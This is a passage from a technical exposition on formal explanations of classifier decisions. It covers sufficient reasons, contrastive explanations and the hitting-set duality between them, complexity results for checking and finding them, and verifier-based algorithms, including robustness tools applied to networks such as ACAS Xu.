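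Researchers had used ETH to show that many other problems take exponential time, and the same argument applied to checking sufficiency. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology, and a network with one feature per variable can compute that negation. If ETH had been true, every algorithm for checking sufficiency in networks with n features would have needed at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some c > 0, but this lower bound no longer has any support.

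The new algorithm may not make sufficiency faster to check. It works on formulas whose clauses have a bounded length, and the usual way to write a network in this form adds variables for the network's units. The exponent in the running time then depends on the number of units, which can be far larger than the number of features, so the guaranteed running time may be worse than that of trying every completion.

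On formulas of realistic size, the algorithm gives no advantage either. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the paper's own parameters, that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard method in practical solvers, which learns a new constraint from each dead end in its search.

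The coNP-completeness theorem does not depend on ETH, so it still holds. When a formula has no satisfying setting, a complete record of the algorithm's run proves this, and that proof is somewhat shorter than earlier ones. These proofs are still not short, so whether short ones exist remains open, as does P versus NP.

The refutation of ETH still calls for some caution about NP ≠ coNP, since many researchers had also believed ETH, partly because nobody had disproved it. But ETH was a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT. There has also been progress in the expected direction. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both proved VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. This doesn't settle P versus NP.

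### Classifiers with easy checks

The hardness proof needs a classifier that can compute any formula. For more restricted classifiers, checking sufficiency can be fast, though finding a smallest sufficient set is often still hard.

| Classifier | Is S sufficient? | Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Fast | Fast |
| Monotone classifier that is fast to run | Fast | NP-complete |
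| Decision tree | Fast | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, straight-line distance, fixed number of neighbours | Fast | NP-complete |
| One nearest neighbour, distance = number of differing features | Fast | NP-complete |
| Three or more nearest neighbours (fixed odd number), same distance | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Multilayer ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Take a perceptron that outputs 1 when 5x1 + 3x2 + 2x3 − 4x4 is at least 3. The instance (1,1,0,0) scores 8, so its class is 1. To test whether {1} is sufficient, we hold x1 at 1 and give every other feature the value that lowers the score most, which is 0 if its weight is positive and 1 if its weight is negative. The result, (1,0,0,1), scores 1, so {1} is not sufficient. For {1,2}, the same method gives (1,1,0,1), which scores 4 and so gets class 1. Checking this one completion is enough to prove that {1,2} is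 sufficient, because no other completion can score lower with these weights.

We can find a smallest sufficient set by the same reasoning. With no features held, the worst possible score is −4, which is 7 below the threshold. Holding x1 at its value in the instance raises the worst score by 5, holding x4 raises it by 4, holding x2 raises it by 3, and holding x3 doesn't raise it. Starting with the largest gains, we get {1,4}, whose worst score is 5. No single feature raises the worst score by 7, so no smaller set is sufficient.

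**Monotone classifiers.** A worst completion is also easy to find if the classifier is monotone, meaning that raising a feature never changes the class from 1 to 0. It sets every free feature to its lowest allowed value for an instance of class 1, and to its highest for an instance of class 0. The plant's control system is monotone, so a single run on (1,1,0,0) proves that {1,2} is sufficient. This proof assumes that the classifier is monotone, which is itself a claim about all inputs. Developers can guarantee monotonicity by construction, for example by building a ReLU network without negative weights.

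Finding a smallest sufficient set remains hard. The network that encodes vertex cover is monotone, since picking more points never uncovers a line. If every feature of the instance is 1, a set of points is sufficient exactly when the network still outputs 1 with all other features set to 0, which means the set covers every line. A smallest sufficient set is therefore a smallest vertex cover.

To check a set of held values in a decision tree, a checker removes every branch that contradicts one of them and looks at the leaves still reachable from the root. The set is sufficient exactly when those leaves all give the same class. In a tree for the plant that tests the pressure sensors first, holding both at high leaves one reachable leaf, whose class is "shut down". Each leaf covers a group of completions, so the work depends on the number of leaves rather than the number of completions.

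Checking sufficiency becomes hard again when many small trees are combined. Take a formula with m terms joined by "or", each with at most three conditions. Make one small tree for each term that votes yes when the term is true, and add m − 1 trees that always vote yes. A majority of the 2m − 1 votes is yes exactly when at least one term is true, so the ensemble computes the formula. Recognising tautologies of this form is coNP-complete, so checking sufficiency for such ensembles is too. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) notes that researchers have also extended the hardness results for smallest explanations to tree ensembles.

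Barceló and colleagues show that, for nearest-neighbour classifiers, how hard it is to check whether a set of features is sufficient depends on the distance measure and the number of neighbours. With straight-line distance, the inputs that are closer to one training example than to another lie on one side of a flat boundary. For a fixed number of neighbours, each class therefore consists of polynomially many regions with flat sides. A set is sufficient if none of its completions fall in a region of the other class, and linear programming can check this quickly.

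If distance is the number of differing features and only the nearest neighbour counts, it is enough to test one completion for each training example of the other class, with all the free features copied from that example. Suppose a completion z is classified differently because its nearest neighbour is y, an example of the other class. Changing the r free features where z differs from y brings z r steps closer to y and at most r steps closer to any other example, so y stays the nearest. With 1,000 training images, at most 1,000 runs would settle the claim about the 40 pixels, even though it covers 2^744 completions.

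This argument fails with three neighbours, because two examples of the other class may both have to be close, and moving towards one can mean moving away from the other. Barceló and colleagues use this conflict to prove hardness when distance is the sum of the absolute differences. Given positive whole numbers such as 1, 2 and 3, they place one training example of class 1 at (0,0,0), another at (2,4,6), and two of class 0 at (1,2,3). (Adding features avoids the need for a duplicate.) An input gets class 1 only if it is at least as close to both examples of class 1 as it is to (1,2,3).

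For this purpose, the best value for each feature is either 0 or twice the number. Choosing 0 favours the first example of class 1 and counts against the second, in both cases by that number, and choosing twice the number does the reverse. Both conditions can hold only if the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Since 1 + 2 = 3, the input (2,4,0) is equally far from all the examples, and the tie-breaking rule gives it class 1. The instance (0,0,0) gets class 0, so the empty set is not sufficient. With 1, 1 and 3 there is no equal split, so the empty set is sufficient. Deciding whether a list of numbers has an equal split is NP-complete, so checking sufficiency here is coNP-complete, even with four training examples.

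## The hitting-set duality and its proof

The two kinds of explanation need very different evidence, yet the complete list of either kind determines the complete list of the other.

A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. It is minimal if removing any element would make it miss one. The theorem has two halves:

- A set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when it is a minimal hitting set for the contrastive explanations.
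- A set of features is a contrastive explanation exactly when it is a minimal hitting set for the sufficient reasons.

In the plant, the contrastive explanations are {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}. Each contains one sensor from {1,2} and one from {3,4}, so {1,2} and {3,4} both hit all four. A set that contains neither pair lacks at least one pressure sensor and at least one temperature sensor, and it misses the contrastive explanation those two form. So {1,2} and {3,4} are the only minimal hitting sets, and they are the plant's two sufficient reasons. Conversely, a minimal set that hits both {1,2} and {3,4} contains one pressure sensor and one temperature sensor, and the four such sets are the four contrastive explanations.

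### The proof

Let S be any set of features.

1. Suppose S misses a contrastive set C, meaning that they have no feature in common. Some input of another class differs from the instance only on features in C. It therefore agrees with the instance on S, which makes it a completion of S with the wrong class. So S is not sufficient.
2. Suppose S is not sufficient. Then some completion of S gets another class. Let C be the set of features on which this completion differs from the instance. None of them is in S, and the completion is a witness that C is contrastive. So S misses a contrastive set.
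3. By steps 1 and 2, S is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive set. It is enough to hit the minimal ones, because every contrastive set contains a contrastive explanation, and whatever hits the smaller set also hits the larger.
4. The sufficient sets are therefore the same sets as the hitting sets for the contrastive explanations. Two identical collections have the same minimal members, so the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets.

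The other half uses the complement rule. If a set C is disjoint from some sufficient set, then the complement of C contains that sufficient set and is therefore sufficient, so C is not contrastive. Conversely, if C is not contrastive, its complement is a sufficient set disjoint from C. The contrastive sets are therefore the hitting sets for the sufficient sets, and the step to minimal sets is the same as before.

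The theorem also covers a classifier that gives every input the same class. Such a classifier has no contrastive explanations, so the empty set trivially hits all of them, and the empty set is the only sufficient reason. In the other direction, no set can hit the empty set, which is consistent with there being no contrastive explanations.

The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so the theorem holds for lookup tables and neural networks, and for both continuous and yes-or-no features. We can also use the theorem to derive explanations that nobody has looked for. The admissions classifier of Shih and colleagues had three sufficient reasons for admitting the applicant with all four features in their favour: work experience and good grades; work experience, first-time status and the exam; and first-time status, the exam and good grades. The minimal hitting sets for these reasons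 are the five pairs of features other than first-time status and the exam. Without running the classifier, we can conclude that it would reject an applicant who lacked only work experience and first-time status, but admit one who lacked only first-time status and the exam.

### From faulty circuits to classifiers

The theorem is older than the study of explanations for classifiers. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), Reiter asked which components of a system could be faulty, given a description of the system and an observation of its behaviour. One example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits with two XOR gates (X1 and X2), two AND gates (A1 and A2) and an OR gate (O1). For the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it should produce a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1, but in this example it produces a sum digit of 1 and a carry of 0.

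X1 and X2 compute the sum digit, so they can't both be working. X1, A2 and O1 can't all be working either, because together they would make the carry 1. Reiter calls a set of components that can't all be working a conflict set. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure is consistent with the observation, provided that everything else works. Here the diagnoses are {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}, which are the minimal hitting sets for the two conflict sets. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are always the minimal hitting sets for the conflict sets. He noted that Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams had independently arrived at the same description, though without formal definitions.

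Logicians use the same relationship to analyse contradictory constraints. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a set of constraints that can't all hold, but could if any one of them were dropped. A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a minimal set of constraints whose removal lets the rest hold together. The MUSes are the minimal hitting sets of the MCSes, and vice versa.

Ignatiev and colleagues extended this to classifiers in 2020. For the plant, their translation uses four constraints of the form "sensor 1 reads high", plus a fifth, "the plant keeps running", which can't be dropped. The five can't all hold. The constraints on sensors 1 and 2 already contradict the fifth, so those two form an MUS, which is a sufficient reason. Dropping the constraints on sensors 1 and 3 removes the contradiction, so those two form an MCS, which is a contrastive explanation. Given this translation, their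 proof is one sentence that cites Reiter.

Marques-Silva also translates explanations directly into Reiter's terms, while conceding that the translation may seem artificial. A feature counts as a working component if it keeps the instance's value, and the "observation" is that the classifier gave a different class. Sufficient reasons then become minimal conflict sets, and contrastive explanations become diagnoses.

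In *Set-theoretic duality*, John Slaney argues that all these results are one simple fact about sets, which researchers in one field after another have found surprising and proved again. If a property is one that a set always keeps when it gains elements, then the complements of the sets that lack the property are exactly the hitting sets for the sets that have it. Slaney calls Reiter's theorem a trivial corollary, and the same goes for the reverse direction, which Stern and colleagues proved for diagnosis in 2012.

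The sizes of the two collections add up to 2^n, where n is the number of elements (for the plant, 7 + 9 = 16). Slaney points out that with more than about 50 elements, nobody can list both collections in full. The minimal sets can be far fewer, but they aren't always.

### Features that every explanation needs

A one-element set hits every set in a collection exactly when its element belongs to all of them. So a feature is in every sufficient reason if and only if it is a contrastive explanation by itself, meaning that changing it alone can change the class. A single input that shows such a change therefore proves that the feature is in every sufficient reason, even if nobody has found any of those reasons. For example, if a higher income alone would have turned a bank's refusal into an approval, every sufficient reason for the refusal includes income.

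Ignatiev and colleagues found a case like this with images. They trained an ensemble of 100 decision trees to distinguish real handwritten digits from fakes made by a generator network, and it classified 80% of the test images correctly. For one real 6, they plotted every pixel that could change the classification on its own. Many were at the edges of the image, far from the digit. The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to use them. By the duality, every sufficient reason for classifying this 6 as real includes all the plotted pixels.

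A feature that lies in some sufficient reason also lies in some contrastive explanation, and vice versa. This is because removing a feature from a minimal hitting set would leave at least one set in the collection unhit, so that set must contain the feature. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) calls a feature irrelevant to a decision if it appears in no explanation of either kind, and uses this definition to criticise Shapley values, a popular measure of feature importance. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's mean output when that feature is fixed, taken over all orders of fixing the features.

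One example is a classifier with four yes-or-no features that outputs 1 only when feature 4 is 1 and exactly one of the other three is 0. The instance (1,1,1,1) gets class 0. Changing feature 1, 2 or 3 alone changes the class, so the contrastive explanations are {1}, {2} and {3}, and the only sufficient reason is {1,2,3}. Feature 4 is irrelevant because it appears in none of these explanations, yet its Shapley value is 0.17, while the other three get −0.12 each. Marques-Silva concludes that such scores can mislead people about which features matter. A defender of Shapley values could reply that they are meant to average over other inputs, and that feature 4 does affect the class of some of these, such as (0,1,1,1). But someone who wants to know why (1,1,1,1) gets class 0 would still be wrong to start with feature 4.

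### How many explanations of each kind there are

Suppose the plant has n pairs of sensors and shuts down when both sensors in any pair read high. When all the sensors read high, each of the n pairs is a sufficient reason for the shutdown. A contrastive explanation must include one sensor from every pair, so there are 2^n contrastive explanations. With 20 pairs, the shutdown has 20 sufficient reasons and 1,048,576 contrastive explanations.

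Sufficient reasons can also outnumber contrastive explanations, so neither list is always the shorter one. If the plant shuts down only when every pair has at least one high reading, each of the n pairs is a contrastive explanation, and there are 2^n sufficient reasons.

Such extremes didn't show up in the models that Ignatiev and colleagues tested. They listed every explanation of both kinds for thousands of decisions by tree ensembles, with 50 shallow trees per class, on six public datasets. On every dataset, decisions had slightly more contrastive explanations than sufficient reasons on average. The lists were longest for the German credit data, which averaged 59.2 sufficient reasons and 66.8 contrastive explanations per decision. The sufficient reasons were longer, with mean sizes of 1.9 to 7.5 features depending on the dataset, compared with 1.4 to 3.6 for the contrastive explanations.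 These models are small, and larger ones may have far longer lists.

### Proving that an explanation is minimal

The asymmetry between the two kinds of explanation reverses when we check whether an explanation contains unnecessary features. We can show that no feature can be dropped from a sufficient reason by giving one counterexample per feature, an input of another class that agrees with the instance on all the other features in the set. For {1,2} in the plant, (0,1,0,0) and (1,0,0,0) are enough. For a sufficient reason of 40 pixels, 40 images are enough. The pixels where each image differs from the instance form a contrastive set that the 40 pixels hit only once.

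For a contrastive explanation, one must show that no smaller set of changes would have been enough, however those changes were made.

| Claim | Evidence for the basic property | Evidence that no feature can be dropped |
|---|---|---|
| S is a sufficient reason | A proof covering all completions of S | One counterexample for each feature in S |
| C is a contrastive explanation | One witness | For each feature in C, a proof that no change to the others alters the class |

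In practice, the reversal often takes few runs. A contrastive explanation with k yes-or-no features has only 2^k combinations of values to try, because all other features stay fixed. For {1,3} in the plant, one only has to run (0,1,1,1) and (1,1,0,1) and check that the plant still shuts down. If the explanation is long or its features are continuous, trying every combination isn't feasible, and a solver has to supply a proof.

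The complexity class DP consists of questions that combine an NP claim with a coNP claim. "Is S a sufficient reason?" is in DP because the minimality of S is an NP claim and its sufficiency is a coNP claim. Christos Papadimitriou and David Wolfe proved in 1988 that deciding whether a set of constraints is minimally unsatisfiable is DP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any question in DP. DP contains both NP and coNP, and is larger than either unless NP = coNP.

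A short translation shows that recognising a sufficient reason is just as hard for networks that can compute any formula:

1. Give each constraint an on-off switch. The features of the classifier are the switches and the variables in the constraints.
2. Let the classifier output 1 when at least one switched-on constraint is false.
3. For the instance, turn all the switches on and set all the variables to 0. If the output is 0, these values satisfy every constraint, so the constraints aren't unsatisfiable and no further question is needed.
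4. If the output is 1, ask whether the set of switches is a sufficient reason.

The set of switches is sufficient exactly when no values of the variables satisfy all the constraints. It is minimal exactly when turning off any one constraint allows the rest to hold together. So it is a sufficient reason exactly when the constraints are minimally unsatisfiable. For example, the two constraints "x is true" and "x is false" are minimally unsatisfiable. With both switches on, one constraint is always false, so the output is 1 whatever x is. If either switch is free, turning it off and choosing x to satisfy the other constraint makes the output 0.

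Recognising a contrastive explanation is a little easier when all features are binary, because there is only one possible witness to try. That leaves only the coNP claim about minimality to check.

### Why the duality gives no short proof of sufficiency

Showing that a set of features hits many contrastive sets does not make up for the lack of a short witness for sufficiency. Suppose the developer of the digit reader collects 10,000 contrastive sets, each with a witness, and shows that the 40 chosen pixels hit all of them. Anyone can check this quickly, but by the duality, the 40 pixels are sufficient only if they also hit every contrastive explanation that the developer didn't find.

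If the list of contrastive explanations is missing even one, a minimal hitting set may not be a sufficient reason. Suppose we know only {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3} for the plant. The minimal hitting sets are then {1,2}, {3,4} and {1,3}. We can't tell from the list that {1,3} differs from the other two, but it isn't sufficient, because the plant keeps running when sensors 2 and 4 are low.

The same thing happens however long the list is. With 20 pairs of sensors, suppose someone has found all but one of the 1,048,576 contrastive explanations. The missing one consists of one sensor from each pair. The 20 sensors it leaves out hit all 1,048,575 explanations on the list, because every other way of choosing one sensor per pair includes at least one of them. They are also a minimal hitting set for the list. But holding those 20 sensors at high doesn't guarantee a shutdown, since the plant keeps running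 if the other 20 all read low.

A list of contrastive explanations is complete exactly when every input of another class differs from the instance on all the features of at least one listed set. Like sufficiency, completeness is a claim about all inputs, so one input can refute it, but in general it has no known short proof. The duality therefore only moves the difficulty from proving that a set is sufficient to proving that a list is complete. A complete list could also be too long to write down.

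An incomplete list of contrastive sets can still prove that a set is not sufficient, because a sufficient set must share an element with every contrastive set. It can also prove a minimum size for every sufficient reason. In the plant, {1,3} and {2,4} have no sensor in common, so every sufficient reason needs at least two sensors, and two witnesses are enough to prove this. Algorithms that use each kind of explanation to find the other start from such partial lists, but they rely on a solver to confirm that a set is sufficient.

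### Where the duality holds and where it fails

The proof works because the input that refutes a sufficiency claim is also the witness for a contrastive set. If the definitions change, the theorem therefore still holds if and only if the same input still serves both purposes.

Ignatiev and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover contrastive explanations aimed at a particular class. Suppose a bank offers no loan, a small loan or a large loan, and a customer with a steady income and an existing debt gets a small one. The bank would offer no loan without the income, and a large loan with the income but no debt. If the customer asks only "why not a large loan?", the one contrastive explanation is the debt, so the debt alone is a minimal hitting set. But the debt doesn't guarantee a small loan, because a customer with a debt and no income gets nothing.

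The debt does guarantee that the loan won't be large. In general, the minimal hitting sets for the contrastive explanations aimed at a class are the minimal sets of features that rule that class out. The proof is the same, with "another class" replaced by "the chosen class".

The duality also fails for closest-world explanations, as Ignatiev and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on counterfactuals. *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the duality paper, notes that the features changed in any of the closest inputs form a contrastive explanation of the smallest possible size. Closest-world explanations leave out the larger contrastive explanations, which sufficient reasons also have to hit.

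Suppose a pump runs when its power is on and at least one of its two valves is open. Currently, the power is on and both valves are open. The contrastive explanations for its running are {power} and {valve A, valve B}, and the sufficient reasons are {power, valve A} and {power, valve B}. The closest-world explanation is only "if the power had been off". The set {power} hits that explanation, but it is not a sufficient reason, because the pump doesn't run when both valves are closed.

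Many safety questions concern only small disturbances of an input. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) defines both sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations for inputs within a distance ε of the instance. The proof of the duality still works if both definitions use the same distance, because any counterexample to sufficiency within that distance is also a witness for a contrastive explanation. The duality can fail if the distances differ, because a set of features can guarantee the class within a small distance and still share no features with a contrastive explanation whose only witnesses lie further away.

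An explanation can allow a feature a range of values, such as an income between $40,000 and $50,000, instead of fixing it at the instance's exact value. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) shows that a hitting-set duality holds between sufficient and contrastive explanations of this kind.

**Explanations without an instance.** A separate duality, published a year before the one for single decisions, involves no particular instance. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) define a global explanation of a class as a minimal combination of feature values that guarantees the class for every input containing it, and a counterexample as a minimal combination that guarantees some other class. Every global explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature, because otherwise one input could contain both and would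 have to belong to two classes.

Marques-Silva's example is a list of rules for recognising dolphins. An animal with gills is not a dolphin. Otherwise, an animal with many teeth is a dolphin. Otherwise, an animal of length 4 is not a dolphin, and any other animal is. The two global explanations for "not a dolphin" are having gills, and having both few teeth and a length of 4. The counterexamples combine having no gills with either many teeth or a length of 3 or 5. Each contradicts the first explanation on gills and the second on teeth or length.

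A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the class of one instance when the other features keep their values, while a counterexample is a set of feature values that guarantees another class whatever the remaining features are. In the plant, the contrastive explanation {1,3} happens to match the counterexample "sensors 1 and 3 are low". For the pump, the counterexamples to running are "power off" and "both valves closed", whatever the pump's current state. If the power is on and only valve A is open, closing valve A stops the pump, so {valve A} is a contrastive explanation. But "valve A closed" is not a counterexample, because the pump can still run if valve B is open.

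The duality doesn't extend to explanations of a classifier as a whole, such as the shortest rule that reproduces all its decisions. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, in *Why this and not that?*, point out that the duality gives such a rule no contrastive counterpart, because a contrastive explanation describes changes to an actual case. They instead define one directly, in one version as the shortest formula that is true of everything in one category and false of everything in another. In their example of pelicans and seagulls, that formula is "has a beak pouch". In general, finding the shortest formula is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, like finding a smallest sufficient set for a neural network.

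## Computing explanations by using each kind to find the other

An input that refutes a sufficiency claim is also a witness for a contrastive set, so a search for one kind of explanation also helps find the other. The search relies on a verifier, a program that takes a model and a stated property and either finds an input that violates the property or reports that there is none. Here the property is that the model gives every completion of a set S the same class as the instance. The algorithms below assume the verifier is correct.

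### Freeing one feature at a time

The deletion algorithm from the first section finds one sufficient reason by trying to free each feature in turn. It keeps a feature fixed at the instance's value only if the verifier returns a counterexample when that feature is free.

Each feature needs only one test, because if freeing it lets the class change while many others are held, freeing it still does so when fewer are held. For the same reason, the counterexamples found along the way prove that the final set is minimal. When the algorithm ends with {3,4} in the plant, the counterexamples (0,0,0,1) and (0,0,1,0) show that neither sensor can be removed.

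The algorithm finds a contrastive explanation when run in the opposite direction. It starts with every feature free and goes through them one at a time, holding each one if the class can still change. In the plant, it can hold sensor 1. It can't also hold sensor 2, because sensors 1 and 2 together guarantee a shutdown. It can hold sensor 3, since the plant keeps running in (1,0,1,0), but then it can't hold sensor 4. The features left free, {2,4}, are the contrastive explanation.

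Each version takes one query per feature. Ignatiev and colleagues point out in their 2020 duality paper that contrastive explanations can be found with fewer queries, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. One way is to ask whether changing at most k features can alter the class, and halve the range of possible k with each answer. With 300 features, nine queries find the smallest k, and the last witness found gives the explanation. Every known algorithm for a sufficient reason needs a linear number of queries in the worst case.

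The algorithm can often use fewer queries than the worst case by freeing many features at once. If the verifier finds no counterexample with half the features free, all of them can be left out of the explanation after one query. If it finds one, the algorithm splits that half and tries again. This reduces the number of queries most when the final set of fixed features is much smaller than the full set.

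### Finding a smallest sufficient reason

The deletion algorithm returns a minimal set, but a different order of features might have led to a smaller one. To find a smallest sufficient reason, a program can build up a list of contrastive explanations and let the list suggest what to test:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Find a smallest set H that hits everything on the list.
3. Run the verifier to test whether H is sufficient. If it is, stop and return H.
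4. Otherwise, take the features that the counterexample changes, shrink them to a contrastive explanation, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

On the plant, the loop might run like this:

| Round | List so far | Proposal H | Counterexample | New contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | {} | (0,0,0,0) | {1,3} |
| 2 | {1,3} | {1} | (1,0,0,0) | {2,4} |
| 3 | {1,3}, {2,4} | {1,4} | (1,0,0,1) | {2,3} |
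| 4 | {1,3}, {2,4}, {2,3} | {1,2} | none | stop |

In round 2, the counterexample changes sensors 2, 3 and 4, but changing sensors 2 and 4 is enough, so the loop adds {2,4}. Adding {2,3,4} would also be correct, but smaller sets rule out more proposals.

The loop must end because there are finitely many contrastive explanations and it never finds the same one twice. Every explanation already on the list shares a feature with H, whereas each new one shares none.

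The final H is a smallest sufficient reason because every sufficient set must hit every contrastive explanation, including those on the list. H is a smallest set that hits the list, so no sufficient set can have fewer features than H. This lower bound holds in every round, even when H fails the test. In the plant example, the proposals have zero, one, two and two features, and these are the successive lower bounds on the size of a sufficient reason. A program that runs out of time can therefore report a range for the size of the smallest sufficient reason, with the size of the last proposal as the lower bound and the size of any set from the deletion algorithm as the upper bound.

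Small contrastive explanations are especially useful for the lower bound. In the digit reader example, suppose that 30 pixels can each change the class alone, and that ten pairs of other pixels can each change it when both pixels in the pair change. No pixel is in two pairs. Every sufficient reason must then include those 30 pixels and at least one from each pair, so it has at least 40 pixels. If the verifier confirms that the developer's 40 pixels are sufficient, 40 witnesses prove that no smaller set is sufficient.

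The loop can finish long before it has found every contrastive explanation. In the plant example, it stopped without finding {1,4}. The version with 20 pairs of sensors, where the two sensors in any one pair are together enough for a shutdown, has 1,048,576 contrastive explanations, but the loop needs at most 821 rounds. It never proposes more than two sensors, since a pair is sufficient, and it never proposes the same set twice. There are 821 sets of at most two sensors out of 40.

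When the smallest sufficient reason is large, this limit doesn't help, and the number of rounds can grow exponentially. Finding a smallest hitting set is also NP-hard, but that step doesn't involve the model, and modern optimisation programs often solve it quickly.

### Listing every explanation

With a small change, the loop lists all explanations of both kinds. When H passes the test, the program records it as a sufficient reason and then proposes only sets that don't contain it. H no longer has to be a smallest hitting set, only a minimal one. In the plant example, the program would record {1,2} in round 4 and might then propose {3,4}, which also passes. Its next proposal, {2,3}, fails and gives the last contrastive explanation, {1,4}. Every set that hits all four contrastive explanations contains {1,2} or {3,4}, so both lists are complete.

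A program can also list contrastive explanations directly, by finding one, excluding it and searching again. Ignatiev and colleagues knew of no comparable method for sufficient reasons when they introduced the combined loop in 2020. They used it for the study of tree ensembles on six public datasets mentioned earlier:

| Dataset | Decisions | Mean seconds (longest) | Mean queries | Mean number of sufficient reasons (mean size) | Mean number of contrastive explanations (mean size) |
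|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 1.4 (13.1) | 88 | 9.4 (5.3) | 11.9 (2.4) |
| Lending | 4,414 | 0.1 (0.8) | 16 | 1.8 (1.9) | 2.0 (1.4) |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 1.0 (8.9) | 157 | 16.4 (6.4) | 21.1 (2.6) |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 0.1 (0.5) | 27 | 2.5 (3.8) | 4.6 (1.5) |
| German credit | 1,000 | 16.9 (193.0) | 748 | 59.2 (7.5) | 66.8 (3.6) |
| Spambase | 2,344 | 2.9 (23.1) | 75 | 8.1 (4.6) | 10.6 (2.3) |

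On every dataset, the contrastive explanations were more numerous but smaller, and they often had only one feature. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that people may prefer them because shorter explanations are easier to interpret. The program needed roughly four to six queries per explanation, so the long lists of explanations account for most of the running time on the German credit data. The spam result is for a simplified problem, in which the researchers kept only ten words per email to make it manageable.

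For images, they generated contrastive explanations in order of size, without trying to complete the lists, and compared the pixels in the 100 smallest with those ranked highest by SHAP. SHAP is a popular tool that estimates Shapley values. The overlap averaged 40% for the classifier of real and fake digits and 60% for one that told 3s from 5s. Two random selections of the same sizes would overlap by less than 10%, so the two methods partly agree, but many pixels that SHAP ranked highly weren't in any of these small explanations.

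For a single decision tree, a polynomial-time algorithm can list all contrastive explanations, even when there are exponentially many sufficient reasons. For each leaf of another class, it finds the set of features whose values in the instance conflict with the path to that leaf. Changing these features is enough to reach the leaf, and every input that reaches it differs from the instance on all of them. The contrastive explanations are therefore the minimal sets among those found, so there are at most as many as there are leaves.

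A small decision tree can have many sufficient reasons for a single decision. One such tree has 41 leaves and reads the first sensor in each of 20 pairs in turn. At the first low reading, it checks the other sensor in that pair and keeps the plant running if that one is low too. It shuts the plant down if the other sensor is high, or if all 20 first sensors are high. When all sensors read high, the contrastive explanations are the 20 pairs. A sufficient reason takes one sensor from each pair, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, sufficient reasons.

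### Tests as robustness queries

An adversarial example is an input that is close to the instance but gets a different class. Researchers have put much work into programs that find such inputs or prove that none exist within a distance ε of the instance. Huang and Marques-Silva show how to use these programs to compute explanations in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023).

Both kinds of explanation can be restricted to inputs within distance ε of the instance. A set of features S is then sufficient if every input within that distance that matches the instance on S gets the same class. To test this, the program holds the features in S fixed and searches within that distance for an adversarial example. The deletion algorithm and the hitting-set loop otherwise stay the same. The test can use any robustness tool that can hold chosen features fixed, reports only genuine adversarial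 examples, and always finds one if one exists.

In one example, a classifier with three real-valued features outputs 1 if x1 is strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x1 is at least x2 + x3. For the instance (1,1,1) with no distance limit, the only sufficient reason is {1,2,3}, because a large enough change to any one feature alters the class. Suppose instead that the absolute changes can add up to at most 1. If x1 stays at 1, x2 + x3 can't exceed 3, which is below 4x1 = 4, so {1} is sufficient. It is also the only contrastive explanation, since moving x1 to 0 or 2 changes the class.

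Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the hitting-set duality survives this restriction for all the usual measures of distance.

The explanations can change with ε, the most each feature can move. For example, a classifier with two features between 0 and 1 might output 0 when x1 + x2 is at most 1. For the instance (1,1), if ε is 0.5, both features must move to change the class, so the contrastive explanation is {1,2} and either feature alone is a sufficient reason. If ε is 1, moving either feature alone can change the class, so the only sufficient reason is {1,2}. A sufficient reason may therefore be short only because ε is small.

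Robustness tools sometimes run out of time without an answer. The deletion algorithm can then keep the feature it is testing fixed, as if the tool had found an adversarial example. The final set is still sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary features. A timeout is worse for the hitting-set loop, which can neither accept the proposed set nor get a new contrastive explanation from it. The current list of contrastive explanations still gives a valid lower bound on the size of the smallest sufficient reason.

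Before this work, exact methods could explain networks with about 20 ReLU units. Huang and Marques-Silva used the verifier Marabou on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with five input features and 300 ReLU units. They computed explanations for three inputs per network, with the distance ε set to 0.05 and 0.1, and allowed up to 80 minutes for each test. The larger distance took longer because the verifier had more inputs to rule out. These networks are more than ten times larger than those explained before, but the guarantee is weaker because the explanations cover only inputs near the instance.

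*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* later added algorithms for finding the smallest contrastive explanations within a given distance, and for listing explanations of both kinds to score each feature's importance.

### Controllers that act repeatedly

A network that steers a robot makes a series of decisions, each affecting the next input. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation for a whole run as a set of features, chosen separately at each step, that force the network to take the same actions throughout. The paper tests several ways of computing such sets.

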